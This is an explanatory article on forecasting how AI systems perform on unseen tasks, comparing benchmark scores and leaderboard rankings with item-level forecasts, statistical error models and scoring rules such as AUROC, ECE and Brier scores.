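# Predicting how AI systems will perform on unseen tasks: forecasts compared with leaderboard rankings

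## What a benchmark score says and what a forecast must add

AI evaluation tests what AI systems can do and how well they do it. Most of it relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or problems with a scoring rule. Researchers give the same benchmark to many systems so that they can compare the results. A leaderboard ranks the systems by their overall scores on one or more benchmarks. Predictive evaluation instead estimates how likely a system is to succeed on a task that was not in the test. Explanatory evaluation also looks for the reason a system succeeds or fails.

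### From one question to a leaderboard

The smallest part of a benchmark is the item, which many papers call an instance: a single question with its own score. AI developers use the questions from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) as a benchmark. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs this contest for pupils who did very well in an earlier round, and gives them three hours to answer 15 questions. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it by comparing two numbers, and a blind guess is right about once in a thousand tries. In February 2024 pupils could sit one of two versions, which MAA's *2024 American Invitational Mathematics Exam (AIME) I & II* describes as having different questions of equal difficulty.

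One of those developers is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. R1 is a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report a score of 79.8% on AIME 2024. Because R1's answers vary from one attempt to the next, the team had it answer each question 64 times, scored each question by the share of correct answers, and averaged those scores.

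*What are the best systems?* (2022) describes the general method for ranking systems on a benchmark. A system's score on a task is usually its mean score over the task's items, $s_{n,t} = \frac{1}{K_t}\sum_{k} s_{n,t,k}$, where $s_{n,t,k}$ is the score of system $n$ on item $k$ of task $t$ and $K_t$ is the number of items in the task. A benchmark with several tasks then combines the task scores into one figure per system, and sorting the systems by that figure produces a leaderboard. DeepSeek's own comparison on AIME 2024 ranks R1 first with 79.8%, followed by OpenAI's o1 with 79.2% and o1-mini with 63.6%, DeepSeek-V3 with 39.2%, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 16.0% and OpenAI's GPT-4o with 9.3%.

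Some public rankings are based on users' votes. Chatbot Arena shows a user two anonymous answers to the user's own prompt, asks which is better, and turns millions of these votes into ratings like those of chess players. The ratings forecast which of two answers a voter will prefer, but not whether either answer is correct.

A model also needs software to take a test. This software, called the harness or scaffold, sends the model each question, tells it how to answer, cuts it off when it runs too long and picks the final answer out of its text. In harder tests, it also gives the model tools and a memory. *Benchmark, Agent, and Tool-Use Harnesses for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey not yet peer reviewed, argues that the harness now determines what a benchmark score means. R1's harness for AIME was simple, but it still involved choices. Guo and colleagues capped each output at 32,768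 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They also found that worked examples in the prompt consistently made R1 perform worse, so they rewrote the prompts of several other benchmarks to leave the examples out. A buyer who runs R1 with a shorter cap, or with worked examples in the prompt, may not get the 79.8% it scored on AIME, because that score was measured under a different setup.

### What 79.8% leaves open

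*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses R1's AIME score of 79.8% as a cautionary example. Someone who knows only that score must forecast the same chance of a correct answer, about 80%, for a very easy question from the contest and a very hard one, even though anyone who looked at the questions would want to give two different numbers.

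A benchmark score is an average, so it can hide differences in how systems perform on individual items. Suppose two systems both score 80% on a thirty-item test. One solves the same 24 items every time and never solves the other six, while the other has an 80% chance of solving each item. They tie on a leaderboard, but the right forecast for any particular item is either 100% or 0% for the first system and 80% for the second.

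R1 seems to sit between these two, nearer to the first. Guo and colleagues also report that R1 found the correct answer at least once in 64 attempts on 90.0% of the AIME 2024 questions. These percentages are consistent with a set of thirty questions from the two 2024 exams combined. On that reading, R1 solved 27 questions at least once and failed the other three on all 64 attempts. A forecast of 80% would have been far too high for those three questions, while the average success rate on the other 27 was near 89%. A forecaster could see this from the item-by-item results but not from the headline figure alone. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) makes the general complaint that aggregate metrics discard the information an evaluator would need to predict responses to new items. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) concludes that anyone who wants to forecast success on single items needs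 results for single items.

The average loses just as much information when the items are labeled by difficulty. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, R1 scored 65.9% overall. It solved every problem labeled easy, 83% of the medium ones and 34% of the hard ones. A programmer who used 65.9% as a forecast would underestimate R1 on routine work and greatly overestimate it on hard problems.

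R1's 79.8% on AIME also does not reliably predict its scores on other mathematics tests. R1 scored 97.3% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and 78.8% on the 2024 Chinese national olympiad for high schools. It scored 61.8% on 366 problems from 93 contests held in 2024, including olympiads and national team selection trials. A forecast based on the AIME score would have been about 18 points too low for MATH-500 and about 18 points too high for the 93 contests.

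### Ranking, predicting, explaining

People try to answer at least three questions with a benchmark score like 79.8%: which system is better on this test, whether a system will succeed on a new task, and why it succeeds or fails.

A large gap in benchmark scores nearly settles which model ranks higher. R1 beat GPT-4o by 70 points on AIME 2024, which is too much to attribute to sampling error. R1 led o1 by only 0.6 points, and DeepSeek's team took o1's score from official reports because they had trouble accessing the model from mainland China. On the 2025 contest o1 was ahead, averaging 12.0 correct answers out of 15 to R1's 11.3. The difference was less than one question in both years, so a careful reader would call it a draw.

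The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates two readings of an accuracy figure. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on one fixed benchmark, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do across the larger population of similar questions. The second reading is already a forecast, but only of an average. To tell easy questions from hard ones, the forecaster must add information about the questions.

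A forecast needs more evidence the further the new task is from the test. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) imagine a system that accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. They think it reasonable to infer that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, though this step may be bigger than they suggest, since olympiad problems mostly avoid university material. Inferring that the system reasons about mathematics like a human expert is a much bigger step, because human reasoning also draws on common sense and adaptability, which olympiad problems hardly test. They use the example to argue that a score is valid or invalid only relative to a particular claim.

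An explanation has to identify something about the task or the system that would change the outcome if it were different. Suppose R1 gets an AIME geometry question wrong. It may be weak at geometry, which would fit DeepSeek's finding that R1 does better in algebra and number theory than in geometry and combinatorics. It may have misread the question, or it may have reached the cap of 32,768 tokens halfway through a sound argument. The score is zero in all three cases, but the forecasts for the next geometry question differ, because raising the cap would fix the third problem but not the first. Zhou and colleagues look for explanations by comparing what an item requires with what a system can do.

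### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

How much we can trust a forecast depends on whether the new task comes from the same mix of tasks as the data behind the forecast. A task from the same mix is called in-distribution, and one from a different mix is called out-of-distribution. A driving instructor who has watched a learner park on the streets around the driving school can predict with some confidence how the learner will park on another of those streets. Those lessons are a much weaker guide to how the learner will back a trailer onto a ferry at night, which is an out-of-distribution task.

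A researcher could run an in-distribution check by fitting a predictor to R1's results on half of the AIME 2024 questions and testing it on the other half. Using the same predictor to forecast whether R1 will spot a faulty clause in a lease would be an out-of-distribution test. Many cases fall between these two. The AIME 2025 questions, for example, are new, but they come from the same contest in the same format, and most people would consider them similar to the 2024 set. Zhou and colleagues count new tasks and new benchmarks as out-of-distribution, which is stricter than holding back some items from a familiar test.

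A benchmark score can also be distorted by what was in the AI system's training data. If the data included the test questions, or close copies of them, the system may have memorised the answers, and its score will overstate how well it can do on fresh questions. Researchers call this contamination. The model underneath R1 has a knowledge cutoff of July 2024, five months after pupils sat the 2024 contest. Guo and colleagues deleted training texts that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question or its solution, about six million texts in mathematics alone, but they concede that this filter cannot catch paraphrases. Partly for this reason, they also ran R1 on AIME 2025, where it scored 75%. The two averages alone are not enough to tell how much of the drop of about five points came from contamination in the older set, harder questions, or luck on a paper of 15 questions.

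### Forecasts without reasons, and reasons without forecasts

Someone can predict a system's failures without understanding them. A commuter may know that the 8:10 train runs late on Mondays without knowing why, and be right to leave earlier. But the forecast stops being good when the timetable changes, and the commuter can't foresee this without knowing what causes the delay.

An assessor is a separate model that learns from past results to predict whether a given AI system will succeed on a given item. It can predict well by using patterns in the wording of questions that no human has noticed or could name. Zhou and colleagues object that people find it hard to interpret the features such opaque assessors rely on, and that these assessors typically extrapolate poorly out of distribution. These objections may not matter much to a company whose tasks stay the same from month to month.

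The opposite failure is a plausible explanation that predicts badly. One example is explaining an AI system's errors by how difficult people find the questions. Zhou and colleagues note that language models may solve extremely challenging college-level problems yet get basic arithmetic wrong. DeepSeek's team saw a milder mismatch in R1-Zero, a sister model of R1. On a set of mathematics problems that humans had graded from level 1 to level 5, R1-Zero sometimes did slightly better at levels 3 and 4 than at level 1. That reversal is weak evidence, because level 1 held only 43 problems and R1-Zero missed one or two of them, mainly in geometry. Level 5 remained the hardest for it. Human difficulty grades therefore carry some information, but they are an unreliable basis for a forecast about a single problem.

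This is why a forecast and an explanation need separate checks. Checking a forecast means comparing its stated probabilities with what then happens, while checking an explanation means changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the result changes too.

### What leaderboards are good for

Leaderboards still have uses. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 110 publications critical of benchmarks, but it also notes that benchmarks let developers compare models, follow progress and find weaknesses at comparatively low cost.

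Comparisons between models work best when a neutral party tests them under the same conditions. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme that tests models from different developers with common data, metrics and scoring. Unlike many public leaderboards, the programme withholds its datasets from developers to limit contamination, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

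A leaderboard also helps a buyer draw up a shortlist. Someone who needed help with contest mathematics in early 2025 could have ruled out GPT-4o because of its 9.3% score and tested R1 and o1 instead. Within a development team, a fixed test shows whether a model is improving. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, a gain that would have been much harder to see without a fixed set of questions. But DeepSeek also used AIME as its main yardstick when choosing which base models to build on, and a test becomes a less independent measure of the result when it is used to guide development. Salaudeen and colleagues compare the extreme case to a school that teaches to the test.

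For a long time, rankings were most of what people needed. A spam filter only sorts mail, so a test set of mail fairly samples its whole job, and its score also serves as a forecast. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) traces today's task-based testing to such narrow systems and points out that it cannot cover unforeseen tasks. General-purpose systems like R1 face such tasks constantly. One user pastes in a contract, the next wants help with a proof or a broken spreadsheet, and a small change in how a user phrases a task can turn success into failure. Bigger benchmarks include more tasks, but users will always bring others. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which presents work that Zhou and colleagues had published in *Nature*, says that benchmarks do not explain failures or reliably predict outcomes on new tasks.

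The European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks in its rules for deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk and therefore place extra duties on their developers. That decision concerns what a model might do across all its later uses, most of which no test covered.

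## Choosing what to forecast and how to score the forecast

A forecast of how an AI system will perform can have different targets. A lawyer about to have a model check one long lease wants the probability that it will check that lease correctly. Her firm, deciding whether to use the model for all its leases, wants the success rate on that family of tasks. A regulator may want the success rate over a much wider population of tasks, most of which nobody has written yet. A buyer choosing among three models may only want to know how they rank.

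These targets need different evidence. Suppose the firm tried the model on 1,000 leases and it handled 900 correctly. If next year's leases resemble this year's, the firm can forecast a success rate of 90%, give or take about two points. The lawyer learns much less from the same trial, because she can't tell from it whether her lease is among the one in ten that the model gets wrong. The buyer can use a cruder test, because a test that is too easy may overstate every model's score and still put the models in the right order. Researchers can check the order with a rank correlation, which measures how well two orderings agree.

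NIST wants evaluators to decide what they are measuring before they run tests. In January 2026 it asked for comments on draft guidance for people who run benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the first of the draft's three parts covers defining the objective and selecting benchmarks, and the later parts cover running tests and analysing results.

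### One score, two accuracies

Most test reports give a single accuracy figure without specifying whether it means benchmark accuracy (on the fixed set of questions) or generalized accuracy (on all similar questions). Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues draw this distinction formally in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026). The average score is a reasonable estimate of both, but its error bars should differ depending on which one it is used to estimate.

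The thirty-item test described earlier shows why. For the system that always solved the same 24 items, benchmark accuracy is 80% with no uncertainty, because another run would produce the same result. Its generalized accuracy is uncertain, because another thirty questions might include four that it can't solve, or nine. The standard error, roughly the typical gap between measured and generalized accuracy, is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 30}$, or about 7 points, and repeating the same test will not reduce it. The other system had an 80% chance of solving each item. After a single run, its benchmark accuracy is also uncertain by about 7 points, but only because of chance in individual answers. Running the test 64 times would bring the standard error below 1 point for both benchmark and generalized accuracy.

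Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged evaluators to treat the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger unseen population, and split the uncertainty accordingly. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, write out both versions for a test with $N$ items and $R$ runs of each:

$$\text{Var}_{\text{generalized}} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{R}\right), \qquad \text{Var}_{\text{benchmark}} = \frac{\mu_w}{NR}$$

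Here $p_i$ is the system's chance of solving item $i$, $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of $p_i$ across items, and $\mu_w$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, which measures the random variation in a single attempt. More runs shrink the $\mu_w$ term, but only more items shrink the $\sigma_b^2$ term.

DeepSeek's 64 attempts at each AIME question removed most of the luck from R1's 79.8% score, but they could not reduce the uncertainty from having only thirty questions. If R1 always failed three of them, as its results suggest, the standard error of its generalized accuracy is at least about five points. The drop of about five points on AIME 2025 is therefore no larger than about one standard error.

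Zhou, Wen and colleagues measured both parts of the variance on programming problems. They gave 16 models the 100 most recent free problems on the practice site LeetCode, with two prompts and five runs of each, and analysed the 99 with complete results. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so repeating them added little information. For the median model, even unlimited repeats would narrow the error bar for new problems by only 14%.

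They also tested the common shortcut of counting all 495 runs under one prompt as separate questions. The resulting error bars were about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set. These figures come from one benchmark at one temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. Repeated runs would probably be more useful at a higher temperature.

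A forecast usually concerns new questions, so it should target generalized accuracy. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes a few exceptions where the specific questions matter, such as a driving theory test whose questions are all public or an important open problem that someone wants solved.

The order of two systems is often easier to establish than the accuracy of either one. If both take the same test, an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, and much of the effect cancels out. Wang calculates the size of this benefit for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If an evaluator treats the scores of two models near 50% as unrelated, the gap between them must reach about 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question cuts this to about 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each question cuts it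 further, to between 2 and 4. Repeats help more here than for a single model's score because much of the remaining variation is luck in individual answers. Small gaps can still be hard to resolve. On the LeetCode problems, Zhou, Wen and colleagues compared models question by question and could not separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking.

### Separating the system, the item and the run

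Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a statistical tool that other fields use widely and AI evaluators rarely do. A basic version for right-or-wrong answers is:

$$Y_{ijr} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p_{ij}), \qquad \log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \theta_i + b_j, \qquad b_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

$Y_{ijr}$ is 1 if system $i$ gets item $j$ right on run $r$, and 0 otherwise. The probability of a right answer is $p_{ij}$, and the logarithm of its odds (the logit) is $\theta_i + b_j$. Here $\theta_i$ is the system's ability, and $b_j$ is positive for items easier than a typical one and negative for harder items. The item effects $b_j$ follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Results vary between runs because each $Y_{ijr}$ is a Bernoulli draw, a coin toss that comes up 1 with probability $p_{ij}$.

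Take a system with $\theta_i = 2$ on a benchmark with $\sigma = 2$. It has an 88% chance on a typical item, a 50% chance on an item one standard deviation harder, and a 98% chance on one that much easier. Its generalized accuracy is the average of such chances over the whole distribution of items:

$$G_i = \int \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i + b)}} \, f(b) \, db$$

where $f$ is the density of the item effects. For this system the average is about 78%, because hard items lower it by more than easy ones can raise it. An evaluator who reported 88% as the expected score would be describing only a typical item. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), which studies how language models degrade under load, uses the same averaging step and warns that coefficients for an individual request are not on the same scale as those for the overall success rate.

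The model learns $b_j$ from the results on item $j$, so it has no value of $b_j$ for an item that nobody has tested. For a new item picked at random, the only forecast it can give is 78%.

An evaluator must also decide which parts of the statistical model to treat as samples from a larger population. Those parts get random effects, like $b_j$, and the rest get fixed effects. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses random effects for items and prompt wordings, because its conclusions are meant to hold for other items and wordings. It uses fixed effects for the AI models, because evaluators choose those on purpose.

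Which effects should be random depends on what is being forecast. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) compares language models that answered the same yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers. It gives the papers a random effect and the questions a fixed one, which makes sense if the same questions will be asked about new papers. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026), a study of models that search for documents, gives random effects to both the datasets and the queries within them. An evaluator who wants to generalize to new benchmarks needs something similar, because a statistical model with item effects alone covers only new questions of the same sort.

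The basic equation also assumes that an item that is hard for one system is hard for all of them, which is only roughly true. Messing broke down the variance of an average score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Differences in difficulty between items made up about 80% of it. Items that were unusually easy or hard for particular models added 10.5%, while the wording of the prompt accounted for only 2.7%. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) also found that system-specific differences in item difficulty were among the main sources of variance. Differences between full runs explained about 1%, and about a quarter of the variance remained unexplained. A GLMM can include a term for each pair of system and item, but predicting that term for a new item requires knowing which abilities the item tests and what the system is good at.

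### NIST's study of 22 models

Keller and colleagues tried their approach on simulated data and on results from 22 frontier language models, which they tested on three benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond consists of difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of reasoning tasks, and Global-MMLU Lite tests knowledge in several languages.

The study compared the GLMM with two methods that work directly from average scores. The simplest divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions to get a standard error. The other uses repeated trials of each question and calculates separate errors for benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. A chart in NIST's *New Report*, which announced the study, shows that the three methods produced similar accuracies on GPQA-Diamond but different 95% confidence intervals. For benchmark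 accuracy, the simplest method's intervals were much too wide. For generalized accuracy, its intervals were valid but the widest of the three, and the GLMM's were the narrowest.

The gain in precision depends on the model's assumptions. NIST says that a well-specified GLMM gives accuracy estimates similar to those from the simpler methods, with less uncertainty, and that the GLMM offers some ways to check whether it is well specified. The basic model above may give too narrow an interval if, for example, the difficulties of real items are far from normally distributed.

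A buyer's conclusion can also depend on which kind of accuracy they compare. NIST points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The buyer could then say that one model did better on the benchmark's questions, but would have little reason to expect it to do better on new ones.

A set of the tested models scored roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks: "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is logically valid. On the penguin task, the models were more consistent on each question and their accuracy varied more between questions, so someone who could pick out the hard questions could forecast the results well. On Formal Fallacies, more of the variation came from models giving different answers to the same question, which a forecaster couldn't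 predict from any information about the question.

The GLMM also estimates how hard each question is. Chemistry questions on GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the models' results. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for language models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. In either case, sorting the questions by those labels would do little to improve a forecast.

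### When there are only a few results

Evaluations of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, can cost hundreds of dollars per task, so evaluators may have fewer than 20 results to work with. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for such cases. The method comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, and uses mixed models with several levels, such as items within subjects and subjects within broader domains. It is also Bayesian, so the evaluator first states which values are plausible (the prior) and then updates the prior with the data.

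The main benefit for small samples is partial pooling, in which results from one group inform the estimates for the others. Suppose a system passes all five tasks in a new domain but has averaged 60% elsewhere. The raw success rate of 100% is hard to believe. If the evaluator gives the earlier record the weight of ten attempts, the estimate becomes 11 successes out of 15, or 73%. The actual method works on the logit scale and learns from the data how much the groups differ, but it also pulls estimates from small samples toward the results of the other groups. This helps when the domains are alike, but it hides real differences in how well the system performs across them.

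An average can also obscure what is being forecast, as an example from Luettgau and colleagues shows. They estimated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at 47% on 1,257 coding items and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items. Pooling all the items gives about 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning items. Their model instead puts overall performance midway between the two domains, with an interval that spans both estimates. They prefer the midpoint, but neither figure is right for every purpose. A company that uses the system mainly for coding would find the 47% estimate more useful.

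They also analysed 11,650 attempts by four models at GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants, with about ten attempts per task in each setup. Most tasks had success rates of either 0% or 100%. A standard binomial model, which lets the success rate depend only on the factors in its equation, fits such data poorly. They therefore drew each success rate from a beta distribution:

$$\theta \sim \text{Beta}(p\varphi, \ (1-p)\varphi)$$

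Here $p$ is the rate that the known factors predict, and $\varphi$ controls how tightly the rates cluster around it. When $\varphi$ is small, most rates are near 0 or 1. This version fitted the GAIA results better. It also suggested that more reasoning effort helped OpenAI's o3-mini at all three levels of difficulty, but helped o1 only on the easy and medium tasks.

Luettgau and colleagues treat two systems as equivalent when the narrower of the systems' two intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. This rule calls for more caution, because a system with only a few results has a wide interval and can be declared equal to another just because it has too little data.

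The paper compares statistical models using a formula that estimates their accuracy on new data from the data used to fit them. It mentions forecasting one set of tasks from another as a possible extension. A proper test of such a forecast would withhold some results from the predictor until it has made its forecasts.

### Ways to hold data back

The least demanding way to test a predictor is to fit it to a random sample of a system's results on a benchmark and have it forecast the rest. This checks little beyond whether the predictor has learned how the system handles that benchmark. Closely related questions on both sides of the split can spoil the check. In MGSM, a test of grade-school mathematics, the same 250 problems appear in ten languages, so a predictor may see the French version of a problem during fitting and the German version in the test. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions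 about only 588 passages. Miller found that accounting for such groups nearly doubled the standard error of a score on MGSM and tripled it on DROP, which indicates how much the related questions have in common. Keeping each group on one side of the split removes the problem.

Forecasting a whole task left out of the predictor's training data is harder. A tester could fit a predictor on the rest of BIG-Bench Hard and have it forecast performance on every question in "Penguins in a Table". A predictor that has only memorised the average score on each familiar task will fail. But this test is easier than it looks if another task uses the same table puzzles under a different name.

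A benchmark held back in full usually differs from the others in the source of its questions, their format and the scoring rule. Predicting results on it is therefore closer to the problem facing a company whose own work resembles no public test. However, the benchmark may share questions with those used to fit the predictor. MATH-500, for example, is a selection from the larger MATH benchmark, so the data used to fit a predictor on all of MATH include every question in MATH-500.

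A split by date uses results up to a certain day to forecast results on items written later. It can show whether a predictor keeps working as tasks change, and it reduces contamination. Zhou, Wen and colleagues chose recent LeetCode problems partly for this reason, but they note that using recent problems doesn't rule contamination out. A new problem can be a light rewrite of an old one, or can be public before a model's training ends. The predictor must also use only information from before the cutoff. A difficulty rating based on later attempts at a problem would leak part of the answer, and so might a predictor that is itself a language model with more recent training data.

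Finally, a tester can hold back all the results of some AI systems, as if forecasting for someone who wants to use a model on the day of its release. This test is too easy if the fitting data include a close relative of the model, such as last month's version or a smaller model that learned from its outputs, because the predictor may only have to copy the relative's results. Leaving out a developer's whole model family is stricter. The tester should also say how many of the new system's own results the predictor may see, since even a short trial can reveal the system's general level.

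This order is only a rough guide. A new system on familiar questions may be easier to forecast than a familiar system on a new benchmark, and a tester can make the check harder by using a new system on a new benchmark. In all of these splits, leakage into the predictor makes its forecasts look more accurate than they are. Contamination of the AI system makes even forecasts made without leakage too high for fresh items. If researchers try twenty predictors and keep the one that does best on the held-back data, they have used that data for fitting and need a new set for the final test.

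### How to score a forecast

After the test, each task $k$ has a forecast $f_k$ and an outcome $y_k$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Three scores are common, and they measure different things.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well the forecasts separate successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, counting a tie as half. Perfect separation scores 1, and giving every task the same forecast scores 0.5. Only the order of the forecasts matters, so a forecaster who said 9% and 3% would score the same as one who said 90% and 30%.

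Expected calibration error (ECE) checks the numbers themselves. The tester sorts the forecasts into bins, such as all those between 80% and 90%, and compares the average forecast in each bin, $\bar f_b$, with the share of successes, $\bar y_b$. ECE is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its number of forecasts $n_b$ out of the total $N$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N} \left| \bar f_b - \bar y_b \right|$$

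A forecaster can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) without distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones, because always forecasting the average success rate gives no calibration error on average. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, and it tends to be higher in small samples even when the forecasts are correct. For example, 50% is the correct forecast for each of ten fair coin tosses, but the share of heads will differ from 50% by about 12 percentage points on average.

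The Brier score is the mean squared error of the forecasts:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_k (f_k - y_k)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. If the true chance of success on a task is $p$, the expected score for a forecast $f$ is $p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$. The second term is zero only when $f = p$, so forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. The first term comes from chance, and no forecast can reduce it. If a system had the same 83% chance on every question in a task, even a perfect forecaster would expect a Brier score of about 0.14. If it always solved the same 83% of the questions and never solved the others, a forecaster who could tell them apart would score 0. Testers therefore learn most from a Brier score by comparing it with another forecaster's score on the same tasks.

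### Easy and hard tasks

A small example shows how the scores behave. A system succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and half of the tasks are easy, so its overall accuracy is 60%. One forecaster knows only this average and predicts a 60% chance of success on every task. Another can tell easy tasks from hard ones and predicts 90% for the easy tasks and 30% for the hard ones.

Both forecasts have an expected calibration error of zero. The constant forecast has an AUROC of 0.5 and an expected Brier score of $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. The two-level forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.15, the average of $0.9 \times 0.1$ and $0.3 \times 0.7$. Three quarters of successes come from easy tasks and seven eighths of failures come from hard ones, so a random success has a higher forecast than a random failure about 66% of the time and ties with it about 31% of the time. Counting ties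 as half, the two-level forecast's AUROC is about 0.81.

Now suppose the system is used for a new job where only 20% of the tasks are easy. Its true accuracy falls to $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 42\%$. The constant forecast is now 18 points too high. The two-level forecast still gives the right probability for each kind of task, so its average over the new mix is also right.

| Share of easy tasks | Forecast | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
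|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% for every task | 0.50 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 90% or 30% | 0.81 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 60% for every task | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 90% or 30% | 0.70 | 0 | 0.19 |

The two-level forecast gets a worse AUROC and Brier score on the new job even though its probabilities are still exactly right. The new job has few easy tasks, so more pairs of successes and failures have the same forecast probability, and more of the outcomes are uncertain. So a drop in either score on a new set of tasks doesn't by itself show that a predictor has failed.

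The two-level forecast stayed accurate after the change because the success rate within each group stayed the same. It can fail if those rates change. If the hard tasks in the new job are harder than the old ones, and the system solves only 10% of them, its true accuracy is 26%, 16 points below the forecast of 42%. A new version of the model, or a harness that cuts off its answers sooner, could also change the success rates.

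Mistakes in sorting the tasks would cause a different error. If the forecaster put one task in five in the wrong group, tasks labelled easy in the original half-and-half mix would succeed 78% of the time and tasks labelled hard 42%. The average forecast would still be 60%, so the overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, but the ECE would be 0.12. In the new job, half of the tasks labelled easy would really be hard, so tasks with that label would succeed only 60% of the time against a forecast of 90%. Testing on random items from the original mix could reveal the sorting mistakes, but not that the hard tasks elsewhere are harder.

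The same arithmetic can also give a high score to a predictor that uses no information about the tasks. If one AI system has a 90% chance of success on every task and another has a 30% chance, a predictor based only on which system is answering gets an AUROC of 0.81 when the tester pools their results, but 0.5 for each system on its own. Pooling an easy benchmark with a hard one has the same effect. To find out whether a predictor can tell one task from another, a tester should calculate AUROC separately for each system and benchmark, and compare the predictor's Brier score with that of a simple forecast based on each system's average on each benchmark.

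## When leaderboard rankings hold on new tasks

A buyer who picks the top model on a leaderboard is forecasting that it will also do best on the buyer's own tasks. An evaluator can test that forecast by ranking the same systems on new tasks and comparing the two rankings.

The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. For $n$ systems with no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

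where $d_i$ is the number of places that system $i$ moves between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose five systems finish in the order A, B, C, D, E on a leaderboard and B, A, C, E, D on new tasks. Four systems have moved by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4 and $\rho$ is 0.8. If A had instead dropped from first to last while the others kept their order, the sum would be 20 and $\rho$ would be 0.

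If the scores behind two rankings are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.69 between the rankings means that about 75% of pairs of systems are in the same order in both, and 0.85 means that about 83% are. Guessing would get 50% of pairs right.

Spearman's correlation has two limits for a buyer. It gives a swap between first and second place the same weight as a swap between fourth and fifth, although only the first swap changes which model is best. It also uses only the models' ranks, not their scores.

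### A competition with hidden tasks

In autumn 2025 the CODS data science conference hosted a competition for AI agents that look after industrial equipment such as chillers. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) compares the public leaderboard with a later test on hidden tasks. All entries used the same language model, LLaMA-3-70B. Teams could change how the agent broke a job into steps on the planning track, and how it carried out those steps on the execution track.

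During the competition, teams saw their scores on 11 public scenarios. The organisers then ran each team's best public entry on 11 new scenarios about other kinds of equipment. Although 149 teams had registered, this left only 20 planning entries and 13 execution entries to compare.

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Entries compared | 20 | 13 |
| Different public scores | 8 | 5 |
| Average public score | 54.0% | 54.5% |
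| Average hidden score | 42.7% | 53.2% |
| Rank correlation, public and hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |
| Largest change in rank | 8 places | 9 places |

Accurate forecasts of rank do not guarantee accurate forecasts of scores, or vice versa. On the planning track, the public ranking held up fairly well on the hidden tasks, but the average score fell by 11 points. On the execution track, the average score barely changed, but the public ranking did not help predict the hidden one.

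The execution result is weak evidence because there were so few entries. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026), a position paper led by the same researcher, gives it a 95% interval of roughly −0.64 to 0.45 and calls it suggestive only. The interval for planning is about 0.35 to 0.87, so the planning correlation is very likely positive.

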